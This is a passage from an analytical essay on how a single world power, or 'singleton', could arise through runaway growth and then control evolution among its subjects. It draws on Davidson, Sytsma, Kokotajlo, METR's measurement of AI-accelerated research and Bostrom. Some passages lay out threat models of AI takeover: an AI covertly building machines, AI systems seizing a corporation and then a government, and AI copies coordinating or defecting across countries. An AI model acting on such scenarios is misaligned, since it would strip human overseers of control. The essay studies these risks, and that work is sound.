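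If the buildup takes a day, a lead of a few years is enormous, even though it would look small in an ordinary arms race. On Gubrud's own figures, the leader would therefore have time to win, and the main obstacles would be deterrence and a lack of will. An AI might not share the politicians' reluctance, so replacing the leading state with an AI fixes one weakness in the argument. It also introduces another, because the AI would have to get its first machines built without anyone understanding what it was doing.

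The leader's head start has to be longer than the time it needs to build up and disarm the others. If the doubling time is a day, a lead of three months might be plenty. If it is 30 days, the sensors alone take 2.4 years, and a rival three months behind would have its own machines long before the leader finished. Leaks and spying would shorten any lead. So would the discovery that such machines are possible, because everyone else would then know where to invest. Nobody knows the doubling time of a machine that has never existed, so nobody can say confidently whether a leader would have enough time.

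Gubrud thought that powers with molecular manufacturing could not maintain a stable armed peace, and that the only way to avoid war was an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime", with countries keeping their own local laws. If that regime could prevent any member from rearming, it would be a singleton created by agreement. He also noted that most of his points would hold for advanced AI even if assemblers turned out to be unworkable. A fully automated industry can, by definition, reproduce itself, although he expected factories that process materials in bulk to do so much more slowly.

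## Taking control of one planet through faster growth

In a fully automated industry, robots would run mines, power stations and chip factories, which would supply the material for more robots. This wouldn't require placing atoms precisely, so the case for an Earthbound singleton would survive even if molecular manufacturing proved impossible. A would-be ruler needs a lead that grows faster than its rivals can copy or block it. Economic growth might provide one, although it would take longer than molecular manufacturing and everyone could watch it happening.

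### Growth that speeds up

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is the fullest statement of this idea. In it, Tom Davidson, who studies how advanced AI might change the economy, asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow everyone else. He calls the piece speculative, but if he is right, that country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

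Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger one stays ahead, but the ratio between them never changes. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. At present a country cannot use its extra output to make extra workers, except by raising children. With AGI it could spend that output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them, so the growth rate itself would keep rising. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

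His graphs use the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *Y*(*t*) is its output after a time *t*, and *k* is a constant that sets how strongly size feeds growth. The equation follows from assuming that an economy of size *Y* grows at the rate *kY*, so that an economy twice as large also grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, *k* is 1/6000, and *t* is in years. (These numbers are illustrative and are not Davidson's.) The leader initially grows by 1 percent a year and the follower by 0.67 percent.

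| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes late. The leader gains only seven percentage points in the first 50 years, but by year 99 its economy is growing at 100 percent a year. In year 100 the equation gives it infinite output, which is impossible, so this kind of growth would have to stop before then. Davidson thinks output would need to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it, and that output might double in weeks with the best possible technology.

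The follower in this example stays 50 years behind the leader, reaching an output of 60 in year 50 and 600 in year 140. It will therefore catch up once the leader hits the limits of technology and stops growing. Davidson makes the same point, and suggests that the leader could make its dominance permanent by taking the resources of space in the meantime. A leader that stayed on Earth would need another way to stop the others from catching up.

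### Trade and foreign suppliers

The example treats each country as a closed economy. If countries trade, the larger trading bloc grows faster, even if the largest single country is outside it. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

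He thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. This makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. China might also pass one half if it led in AI, especially if building superintelligence took a huge industrial effort. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

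A country with most of the world's output may still be unable to manage alone. No country makes every part of an advanced chip, and an America cut off from the Dutch company ASML would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print chips. Davidson replies that a leader could accept the loss. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its majority and resume its growth. When economies double every year or faster, a few bad months matter little compared with permanent dominance. The leader could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate trade terms that let it pull ahead.

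This reply holds only if every country loses about the same share of its output. Suppose a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world, which made the machines the leader needed, lost only one-third. The leader would then produce 20 percent of the former world total, and the others about 27 percent. Separating gradually is safer for the leader, but it gives the suppliers time to notice and raise their price.

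### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader fairly convincing. Copying a technology is much easier than discovering it, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century. AI already spreads this way. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing that performance improved with more computing at the time of use, which made it much easier for others to build similar models. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built R1 by copying and improving on American training methods. A country that sells access to its AI lets others train on what the AI produces. It also can't realistically keep rivals from ever buying a robot and taking it apart.

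Private American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. In Davidson's scenario, the United States has abundant mental labor, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers are elsewhere, so these companies compete for foreign customers. German workers follow instructions from American AI systems to build better robots with German machines, and these robots then build the next generation in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but a ban would make the country poorer in the short run and might hand the customers to Chinese companies.

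He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. In the most likely version, an American-led bloc extends the existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. In another, a small group seizes the American government and then wants to control the rest of the world too. He is unsure whether either would try this, or how well it would work.

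Daniel Kokotajlo came to a similar worry from a different direction. In 2019 he argued that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even during a "soft takeoff", in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times faster. A technological lead of 30 years would plausibly have been enough to take over the world during and after the Industrial Revolution. If everything sped up, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the argument. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.)

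His mistake was to confuse two measures of a lead: how many ideas the leader has that the follower lacks, and how long the follower will take to get them. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart as they accelerate, but the second is still three seconds behind. The same happens to the two countries in the table. Kokotajlo then supposes that nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which the follower can use too. The leader's stock of secret ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a stock of secrets that used to give a two-year lead gives one of about ten weeks. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

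The correction does not rule out a decisive advantage under gradual progress. Kokotajlo still thought a single corporation would probably get one if it was doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research when the takeoff began. He reported that Paul Christiano, who doubted that a small group could outcompete everyone else, agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily. A commenter added that leaks and spying may not speed up as much as the technology does, because they depend on people and institutions. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure it would help enough.

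The mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) implies that improvements shared between organizations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organization's research would be on its own. In those conditions, a project that cut itself off to keep its work secret could lose the acceleration it wanted for itself.

The last objection Davidson considers is that a winning bloc could itself split. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson offers several replies and finds two especially compelling. A common ideology could hold the bloc together, and a single country could rely on its government to stop half of its economy from breaking away. The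 second reply is stronger, because people who agree while they have a common enemy often disagree afterwards. But that reply only works for a bloc that has already become something like a state.

### One company and its factories

Secrecy and coordination would be easier for a company than for a country, so Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's mental labor, adjusted for quality. It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital. Davidson estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. He supposes, generously, that the company has acquired $1 trillion of it with nine months left before its monopoly ends. If its factories and robots could copy themselves every month, it would finish with $512 trillion.

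As with microscopic replicators, success depends on the doubling time, since growing from 1 to 400 takes 8.6 doublings. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the growth would take almost nine years instead of nine months, giving rivals ample time to build their own AI. He first said that he would bet against a company managing it. He later added that it was more plausible if AI had already rapidly improved its own software, because such an AI might design much faster factories.

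A country whose economy doubled every year could be patient, since it would have an army and could tax its companies. A company trying to take control through faster growth would have to operate where some government could send inspectors or soldiers, and that government would have strong reasons to do so.

### Leads that compound

Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, has turned the disagreement about copying into a formal model. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines such an advantage as an initial lead that feedback within the economy keeps widening until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following one in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they have to run it.

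There are three ways for the leader to pull away. In the first, an intelligence explosion, better AI makes AI research faster, so the gap in quality feeds itself. In the second, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel, companies learn from using AI widely, the lessons improve the AI, and the improved AI finds more uses. This can work even while the follower is copying. If hardware is plentiful, the gap grows when

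*βρ* > *λ*(technology) × *λ*(deployment).

*β* is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and *ρ* is how strongly better technology widens use. The two *λ*s are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would change by themselves, and both are negative when the gaps tend to close. If each gap closed at 20 percent a year, the right-hand side would be 0.04, and the leader would pull away if *β* and *ρ* were both above 0.2. In the third way, the leader uses its extra income to buy chips and data centers faster than the follower can, and a shortage of hardware then protects its lead.

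Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. In 2,024 of them, about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of those runs, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and two depended on the flywheel alone. His shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the typical time to reach this gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

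Sytsma drew the self-feedback of technology evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50. Any positive value counts as an intelligence explosion, so five eighths of his runs assumed one from the start, and the results should not be read as odds. To set the top of the range, he assumed that half of all software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's speedup stays out of rivals' hands. He chose both figures for simplicity, and the second is roughly the quantity that Davidson says he doesn't know. The simulations show what would follow if the feedback were strong, but they give little reason to think it will be.

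The few cases without an intelligence explosion are more informative because they show that a leader can pull away even while its technology is leaking. The leader is also easier to stop in these cases. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower acted once the leader was five times richer. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips and hardware growth prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. Acting earlier generally worked better. It is unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such restrictions, unless it controlled something the leader could not replace.

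### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The fastest versions of the growth argument start with AI that speeds up AI research, and there is now some direct evidence that this is happening. The most detailed evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on its released and unreleased models, computing and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

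METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it. If so, AI now adds about 0.7 years of progress, at the old pace, to every year of work.

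The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica notes that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but the models improved only about twice as fast. Either the employees greatly overestimated their gains, or most of those gains did not lead to better models.

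A speedup can be large without sustaining itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities to determine whether a speedup will sustain itself. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Suppose, for illustration, that AI that is 10 percent better raises research output by 5 percent, and that this makes the next AI 4 percent better. The second round then adds 1.6 percent and the third less than 1 percent, so the effect dies away. If the first 10 percent instead led to another 11, each round would be bigger than the last. This happens when the elasticities around the loop multiply to more than one.

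Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger. The futurist Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Both calculations came before METR's assessment, which surprised many people who follow the subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

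METR's finding suggests that Naam underestimated the strength of the loop, but it does not show that the loop has passed the dividing line. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up. A loop that has passed the line may not stay past it, since research can get harder or chips can run short. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that we cannot infer how fast growth will be from the existence of a feedback loop. METR saw no major bottleneck that would slow Anthropic over the next year, but judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

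This evidence doesn't show that one country could outgrow the world, for two further reasons. First, the measured acceleration is in software, but Davidson's argument also depends on robots and factories multiplying. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the possibility that AI gets steadily better at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. Second, METR studied only one company. If its competitors are speeding up by the same amount, as OpenAI's and Google's own statements suggest, no company's lead is growing.

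### From the largest economy to a singleton

Even if the acceleration comes, the leading country keeps its secrets, and it ends up with 98 percent of world output, it is not a singleton if a country with the other 2 percent has nuclear weapons. North Korea has them today with a far smaller share. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce, and Davidson leaves military responses out of his analysis.

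Rivals might also go to war rather than wait, as in the catastrophe that Zweibelson feared. Economic growth is slow and visible, so it gives rivals a motive and an opportunity to strike first. In the example with outputs of 60 and 40, the follower still has a third of the world's output after 50 years. If its leaders understand that their share will keep shrinking, they know that they will never be in a better position to fight. Sytsma's finding that early action works better would give them another reason to fight early.

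This objection is strong against a leader that announces its plan, but war would not necessarily follow. Attacking a country with a large nuclear arsenal would be suicidal, and the leader's rivals would be getting richer even as their share fell: in the table, the follower's output almost triples. Governments often accept a slow relative decline that they would never accept if it were demanded all at once. Rivals might instead turn to sabotage, theft of technology or an embargo, which would slow the leader without starting a war that nobody could win.

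To become a singleton, the leader would have to use its wealth to control what other states can do. It would need to make their nuclear weapons useless or persuade them to disarm, and then detect and stop any attempt to rebuild. It would also need to keep them from catching up once its own growth slowed. Wealth would help a great deal. In Sytsma's example, a leader with 100 times the follower's income that invested a tenth of it in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income every year. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that anyone with more than half of the world's output could probably take over by plain military force. That doesn't follow while other states can destroy the leader's cities, but it is much more plausible if the leader can buy effective defenses.

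The leader could also offer every other country a share of its wealth in exchange for joining a security regime like the one Gubrud proposed. Each step would take place on Earth or use satellites launched from it.

### Obedient AI and AI that acts for itself

In most of these scenarios, people are in charge and AI obeys them. Sytsma assumes this and does not model loss of control. Obedient AI matters here mainly because a ruler would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. Davidson points out that a small group which had staged a coup could use obedient AI to automate the government and much of the economy. It could then block the sales that spread technology, whatever the companies or the public wanted, and keep a bloc from splitting. The resulting singleton could be a person, a committee or a state, depending on whom the AI obeyed.

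An AI with goals of its own would start with no country or factories, so it would first have to get control of someone else's. Kokotajlo thinks size matters less here than people suppose, because small groups have often gained control of large ones. He imagined a corporation's AI systems taking over the corporation, which then took over the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" rather than by fighting the United States. In that case, people would produce the growth, and the AI would need to take control only at the end.

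Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. METR found that human researchers at Anthropic remain in control of the process, so the present acceleration comes from people using AI.

This distinction also weakens the objection about copying. If American AI teaches German workers to build robots in German factories, Germany gets richer without being dominated by the United States. But copies of one AI system, or a few similar ones, would then be running factories in both countries. If those copies had common goals and could coordinate, it would not matter to them which country owned the machines, and the same spread of technology that protected countries from one another would have put the AI in charge of more of the world. Kokotajlo describes a similar scenario in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to defect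 and form their own coalition. Agreeing with one another would be hard for them, since systems built by rival companies might have little in common except that people no longer controlled them.

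## How a singleton can stop evolution beneath it

A world governed by a single republic or by a coalition of AI systems would still contain many agents. Some would copy themselves or expand faster than others, and their share of the population would grow even if the ruler didn't want it to. If the fastest-growing agents also wanted to rule, they would eventually threaten the ruler. A singleton must be able to prevent internal threats, so it needs a way to control evolution among its subjects. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that a singleton, and only a singleton, could do this.

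### When selection happens

Selection is the change in a population that occurs when heritable variants reproduce or spread at different rates. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals must vary, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in these traits. The conditions don't mention genes, so customs that parents teach their children could also meet them. They don't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population will rise.

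Lewontin described a test-tube experiment in which Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy strands of RNA. Before they added a chemical that interferes with the copying, the original strand and a resistant mutant both doubled in number every minute. With the chemical, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutants to originals would grow about 40,000-fold in an hour. Adding one chemical was enough to change the fitness function, which is the rule, set by the environment and by institutions, that determines how fast each type reproduces or spreads.

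Computer programs can easily meet all three conditions. Copying one takes seconds and normally introduces no errors, and altered versions are common because people keep editing programs. Firms meet the conditions much less well. Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that firms compete and go bankrupt but barely evolve, because a spinoff doesn't resemble its parent closely enough. DNA picks up about one error per 100 million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3 percent advantage can spread over 768 generations and still be intact for later genes to build on. Firms have had perhaps ten generations, and their complicated features come mostly from the people who designed them.

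States are an even worse fit, since there are only about 200 and they seldom split. Similarly, among living things, genes turn over quickly and copy very faithfully, while species turn over very slowly, according to the Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001).

Perry Metzger had said that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation." Yudkowsky's reply works well against cumulative selection, which can produce complex organs such as the eye. But a ruler also has to worry about simple sorting, in which a type that already exists becomes common. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined self-copying machines with a circuit that stops the copying at a set point. If an error disabled the circuit in one machine, its descendants could multiply without limit after a single step of selection. Bostrom's argument needs only sorting, so it can apply to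 firms and states even if they never evolve anything complicated.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom argues that the development of life on Earth from single cells to people doesn't show that evolution tends toward better things. Anyone able to study the past must live on a planet where evolution went at least that well. If life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, observers on the rest would still see a record like ours. Even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable, the next stage of evolution might be bad.

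In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads find it cheaper to buy arithmetic, language and eventually even personal decisions from specialized modules than to do these things themselves. Uploads that keep their own abilities are like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, and they gradually lose out. The world might end up full of complex, intelligent systems, none of them conscious. Bostrom worries that these systems would have no welfare, so their wealth would benefit nobody. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much as one made of neurons. He concedes that the most efficient arrangement might be a mind of roughly human size, but sees no good reason to count on it.

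In the other scenario, the workers are still conscious but have given up love, games, art, conversation and everything else that people enjoy for its own sake, because endless repetitive work turns out to be the fittest way to live.

Such outcomes seem far-fetched partly because people today don't come close to maximizing their reproduction. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm at every opportunity, but hardly any men do. Our desires evolved under other conditions and have not adapted to current ones. Humans also reproduce slowly, which has let economies grow faster than populations and incomes rise.

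Uploads would remove this second brake, because an upload could copy itself almost instantly and the copy would need no childhood. If their numbers doubled in days, any government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Average income would then fall until most uploads could not afford to make another copy.

Bostrom thinks humor, music and dancing could survive as signals, just as peacocks keep their burdensome tails because peahens prefer them, but he is skeptical. Uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities with far fewer resources than a display takes. Some displays, like fashion contests or gang violence, also have no value in themselves.

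He argues only that if evolution is heading somewhere terrible, people can avoid disaster only by taking control of it. He doesn't claim that either scenario is the default, so his argument is little help in deciding how worried to be. But whether a singleton could control evolution doesn't depend on how bad uncontrolled evolution would be. Even a tyrant who cared nothing for art or friendship would have to stop the fastest-growing subjects from replacing the loyal ones.

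### Copies that cannot evolve

Bostrom sees only two possible remedies. A ruler could prevent unwanted types from arising or change the fitness function so that they don't prosper.

Random copying errors are the easiest source of new types to deal with. An upload could check repeatedly that a copy was identical to the original before running it. For molecular machines, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, recommends encrypting any blueprint that a self-copying device carries, so that a single error scrambles all of it. Most organisms can survive small changes to their DNA, and evolution depends on the few changes that help. Nearly every error in an encrypted blueprint is fatal, so there are almost no slightly better variants for selection to favor.

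*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes further safeguards. A machine can carry a checksum, a number calculated from its blueprint, and stop building or destroy itself if the two no longer match. Designers can also prevent machines from exchanging instructions, since exchanging genes through sex is one of the main ways organisms produce new combinations of them. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein 2006) mentions a "broadcast architecture," in which machines carry no blueprint and build only from instructions sent by a transmitter.

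A rough calculation, which comes from no published source, shows how reliable a checksum could be. The sensors in the earlier example, one for every square meter of the Earth, would weigh as much as about 3 × 10²⁶ replicators of the size Freitas considers. A random error has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of passing a 128-bit checksum. Even if all those replicators had corrupted blueprints, the chance that any passed would be about one in a trillion.

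This assumes that the checking mechanism still works. A checksum also can't detect a fault in the machinery that leaves the blueprint unchanged. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Chris Phoenix's example of a badly built robot arm that tends to build other arms with the same defect. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold, and doubts that they would often help a machine reproduce. He imagines a fault that cuts copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. If one machine in a million had it, the faulty type would take about 63,000 years of nonstop copying to reach half the population. But he made up the size of the advantage, and a fault that broke an off switch could spread much faster.

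Jacobstein acknowledges that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most controls built into the designs. He suggests an active immune system to find and disable rogue machines, but warns that someone might turn it against itself.

Exact copying is much less useful for controlling agents that think. Two uploads that start out identical may have quite different ambitions a year later because they have had different experiences. Bostrom notes that growth, learning, new ideas and new combinations of mental modules could all produce unwanted types of agent, even without copying errors. To prevent this, a ruler might have to ban experiments, self-improvement and social change, and Bostrom thinks such a fossilized world would be undesirable in itself.

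Some people alive today would willingly copy themselves as often as they could and give up leisure to do it. If even a few of them became uploads, their copies would multiply even without any new mutation. Bostrom concludes that prevention can only help a little, for example through laws against building powerful AI that is hostile to human values.

I think he is right about minds but too pessimistic about simple machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes a similar distinction when it says that replicators become less safe as they gain the ability to learn from their surroundings. A sensor or a mining robot can do its job without changing its goals, so exact copying might be enough for most of a singleton's equipment. Exact copying might also slow development, since the same book says that evolving hardware, left unchecked, would probably develop capabilities faster than centrally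 planned machinery. A singleton could accept slower development more easily than a country with rivals could.

### Taxing the faster type

The other remedy is to change the fitness function. A government could ban outsourcing, but it would presumably be the best way to do many tasks, so Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidize the kinds of mind worth keeping. Uploads would then outsource only where it brought the greatest returns. He calls the agents he wants to protect "eudaemonic," meaning they are conscious and still enjoy things for their own sake. Robots without feelings could still do useful work and even own property, provided they left eudaemonic agents enough to live on.

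An illustration, again not from any published source, shows what a tax can do. Suppose a slow type grows 2 percent per period and a fast type grows 3 percent, and that the fast type starts as 1 percent of the population. After *t* periods, the ratio of fast to slow is

(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)ᵗ,

which reaches one, meaning equal numbers, after about 471 periods.

| Periods | Fast type's share |
|---|---|
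| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.6% |
| 300 | 16% |
| 471 | 50% |
| 942 | 99% |

If a period is a year, the fast type takes nearly five centuries to catch up. If a period is a day, it takes about 15 months, and if a period is 1,000 seconds, it takes about five and a half days.

Now suppose the government takes a third of whatever the fast type gains. Both types then grow 2 percent per period, and the fast type stays at 1 percent of the population. Its members still produce more than the others, but they no longer spread faster. A higher tax would shrink their share. If the fast type had already reached half the population, taking half of its gains would bring it back to 1 percent in about 935 periods.

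The hard part would be identifying who owes the tax. A member of the fast type that can pass for slow keeps growing at 3 percent, so the tax makes selection favor evasion. The government would have to keep improving its inspections for as long as the tax lasted and catch new kinds of evasion before they became common.

In a free market, people who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them, but Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough on its own. The more productive types might steal from the others or get laws passed in their own favor. Eudaemonic agents might change their values, or have descendants who don't share them. And even if everyone wanted such agents to exist in the far future, each person could leave the expense to others.

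### A neighbor that doesn't pay

The tax works as long as nobody outside it is growing faster. Suppose a neighboring power consists entirely of the fast type, collects no tax, and starts with 1 percent of the two powers' combined population. If the first power spends its tax revenue on things that don't add to growth, it grows 2 percent per period while its neighbor grows 3 percent. After 471 periods, their populations are equal. The fast type is still only 1 percent of the first power's population, but it now makes up just over half of the combined population. Giving the revenue to the slow type would delay the neighbor by only about five periods.

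A local power that stops selection among its own members can still face selection among rival powers. A level of selection is the kind of unit among which selection acts, such as cells, individuals or states. Okasha (2009), in *Units and levels of selection*, notes that selection can act at two levels at once while free-living units are joining into a larger whole. Bostrom argues that a local power faces selection by its rivals whenever it sacrifices productivity to protect eudaemonic lives. If its leaders expect to be outcompeted, they might abandon the policy long before a rival overtakes them.

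The Price equation, named after George Price, makes the argument exact. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* gives the simple version, which can be written

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*wδ*).

Here *z* is the trait of interest and Δ*z̄* is the change in its average over one generation. An individual's relative fitness, *w*, is its reproduction divided by the population's average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to reproduce more. The last term is an average over the population, in which *δ* is how much an individual's offspring differ from it in the trait. Learning, copying errors and recombination can contribute to this term.

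In the example, let *z* be 1 for the fast type and 0 for the slow type, so the average of *z* is the fast type's share. With no tax and perfect copying, the covariance is about 0.0097 percentage points in the first period and 0.24 percentage points when the types are equally common, and the tax reduces it to zero.

Price also produced a multilevel version, which, as Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, explains, divides selection into components between and within groups:

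Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[Cov(*w*, *z*) within each group] + E(*wδ*).

*W* and *Z* are the average relative fitness and average trait of each group, and larger groups count for more. The first term is selection between groups, the second is the average selection within them, and the third is again imperfect inheritance. In the example with two powers, the second term is zero because one power taxes away the difference and the other contains only one type. All of the change comes from the first term.

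A singleton is the only group, so there is no covariance between groups and the first term is zero whatever its tax policy. The other two terms remain. Okasha explains that in a single population without groups, selection on a trait equals the covariance between fitness and that trait. Becoming a singleton therefore leaves a ruler free to control evolution, but the ruler still has to act to control it.

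A review of Okasha's book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* points out that the equation's between-group term can register selection whenever groups with a higher average trait also have higher average fitness, which could happen merely because one group contains fitter individuals. In the tax example, the groups do cause the difference, since the same fast type grows more slowly under one government than under the other.

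Bostrom's claim that *only* a singleton can control evolution is open to more serious objections. He distinguishes between agents that die out and agents that survive as a shrinking share of the world. A power with nuclear weapons and secure borders might remain eudaemonic for a very long time while its neighbors grew richer. He regards even this as a disaster, because the neighbors would use resources that could have supported better lives. But this lost opportunity doesn't show that local control must fail. It would fail only if the neighbors could use their wealth to conquer the power, or if the power gave up its policy under pressure.

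Several powers could also agree to impose the same tax. If they all reliably enforced it and stopped anyone from leaving, no untaxed competitor would remain. Bostrom would count such an alliance as a singleton, so his claim is partly true by definition. He thinks a war could have the same result if agents could permanently commit themselves to one side and the winning coalition included some eudaemonic members. Forming a singleton beforehand would avoid the waste and danger of the war.

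None of this depends on the size of the singleton's territory. The between-group term is zero whether the singleton rules one planet or a thousand, although a rival that escaped to space could make the term matter again.

### How bodies police their cells

Animals and plants have had to deal with selection inside a group for hundreds of millions of years. A body is a group of cells, and a cell that divides faster than it should can leave more descendants at the expense of the rest. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Hoenigsberg's explanation that a harmonious body could evolve only if something controlled cell lineages that multiplied by neglecting their functions.

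The same conflict occurs inside cells. Lewontin describes a mutant form of the mold *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles suppress the normal ones and spread through the cell. Molds that contain only the abnormal particles die, so selection among molds opposes selection among particles. In house mice, some genes get into more than their fair share of sperm but kill or sterilize animals that inherit two copies. A small population can become extinct when a gene that causes sterility becomes universal, so selection acts on chromosomes, mice and populations at once.

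Biologists have identified several ways bodies reduce these conflicts, each of which weakens one of the three conditions for selection. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry emphasized that most animals grow from a single fertilized egg, so their cells start with nearly identical genes and there is little variation. Leo Buss, in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), pointed to animals that set aside their reproductive cells early in development. In these animals, a mutant muscle cell may multiply, but it cannot pass its mutation to the animal's offspring. Richard Michod, in *Darwinian Dynamics* (1999), analyzed both this separation and policing, which reduces the advantage a selfish cell can gain.

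A singleton could copy all three methods. It could start its workers from one verified original, let only a few protected facilities make new ones, and destroy or restrict any that multiplied without permission. Success at work would then not give a worker the right to reproduce, so a type of factory robot could not become more common merely by gathering more material than the others.

Cancer develops when the body fails to police its own cells. Lewontin treats it as natural selection among cells, in which some lose the normal controls on division and crowd out their neighbors. Radiation and chemotherapy work partly by changing the fitness function, since they harm dividing cells most. But tumors often contain a few resistant cells, which multiply while the others die. A singleton's taxes and inspections could likewise select for subjects that resist them. Roughly one person in five develops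 cancer. That rate is low given that a body has tens of trillions of cells, but a government meant to last indefinitely would need a lower one.

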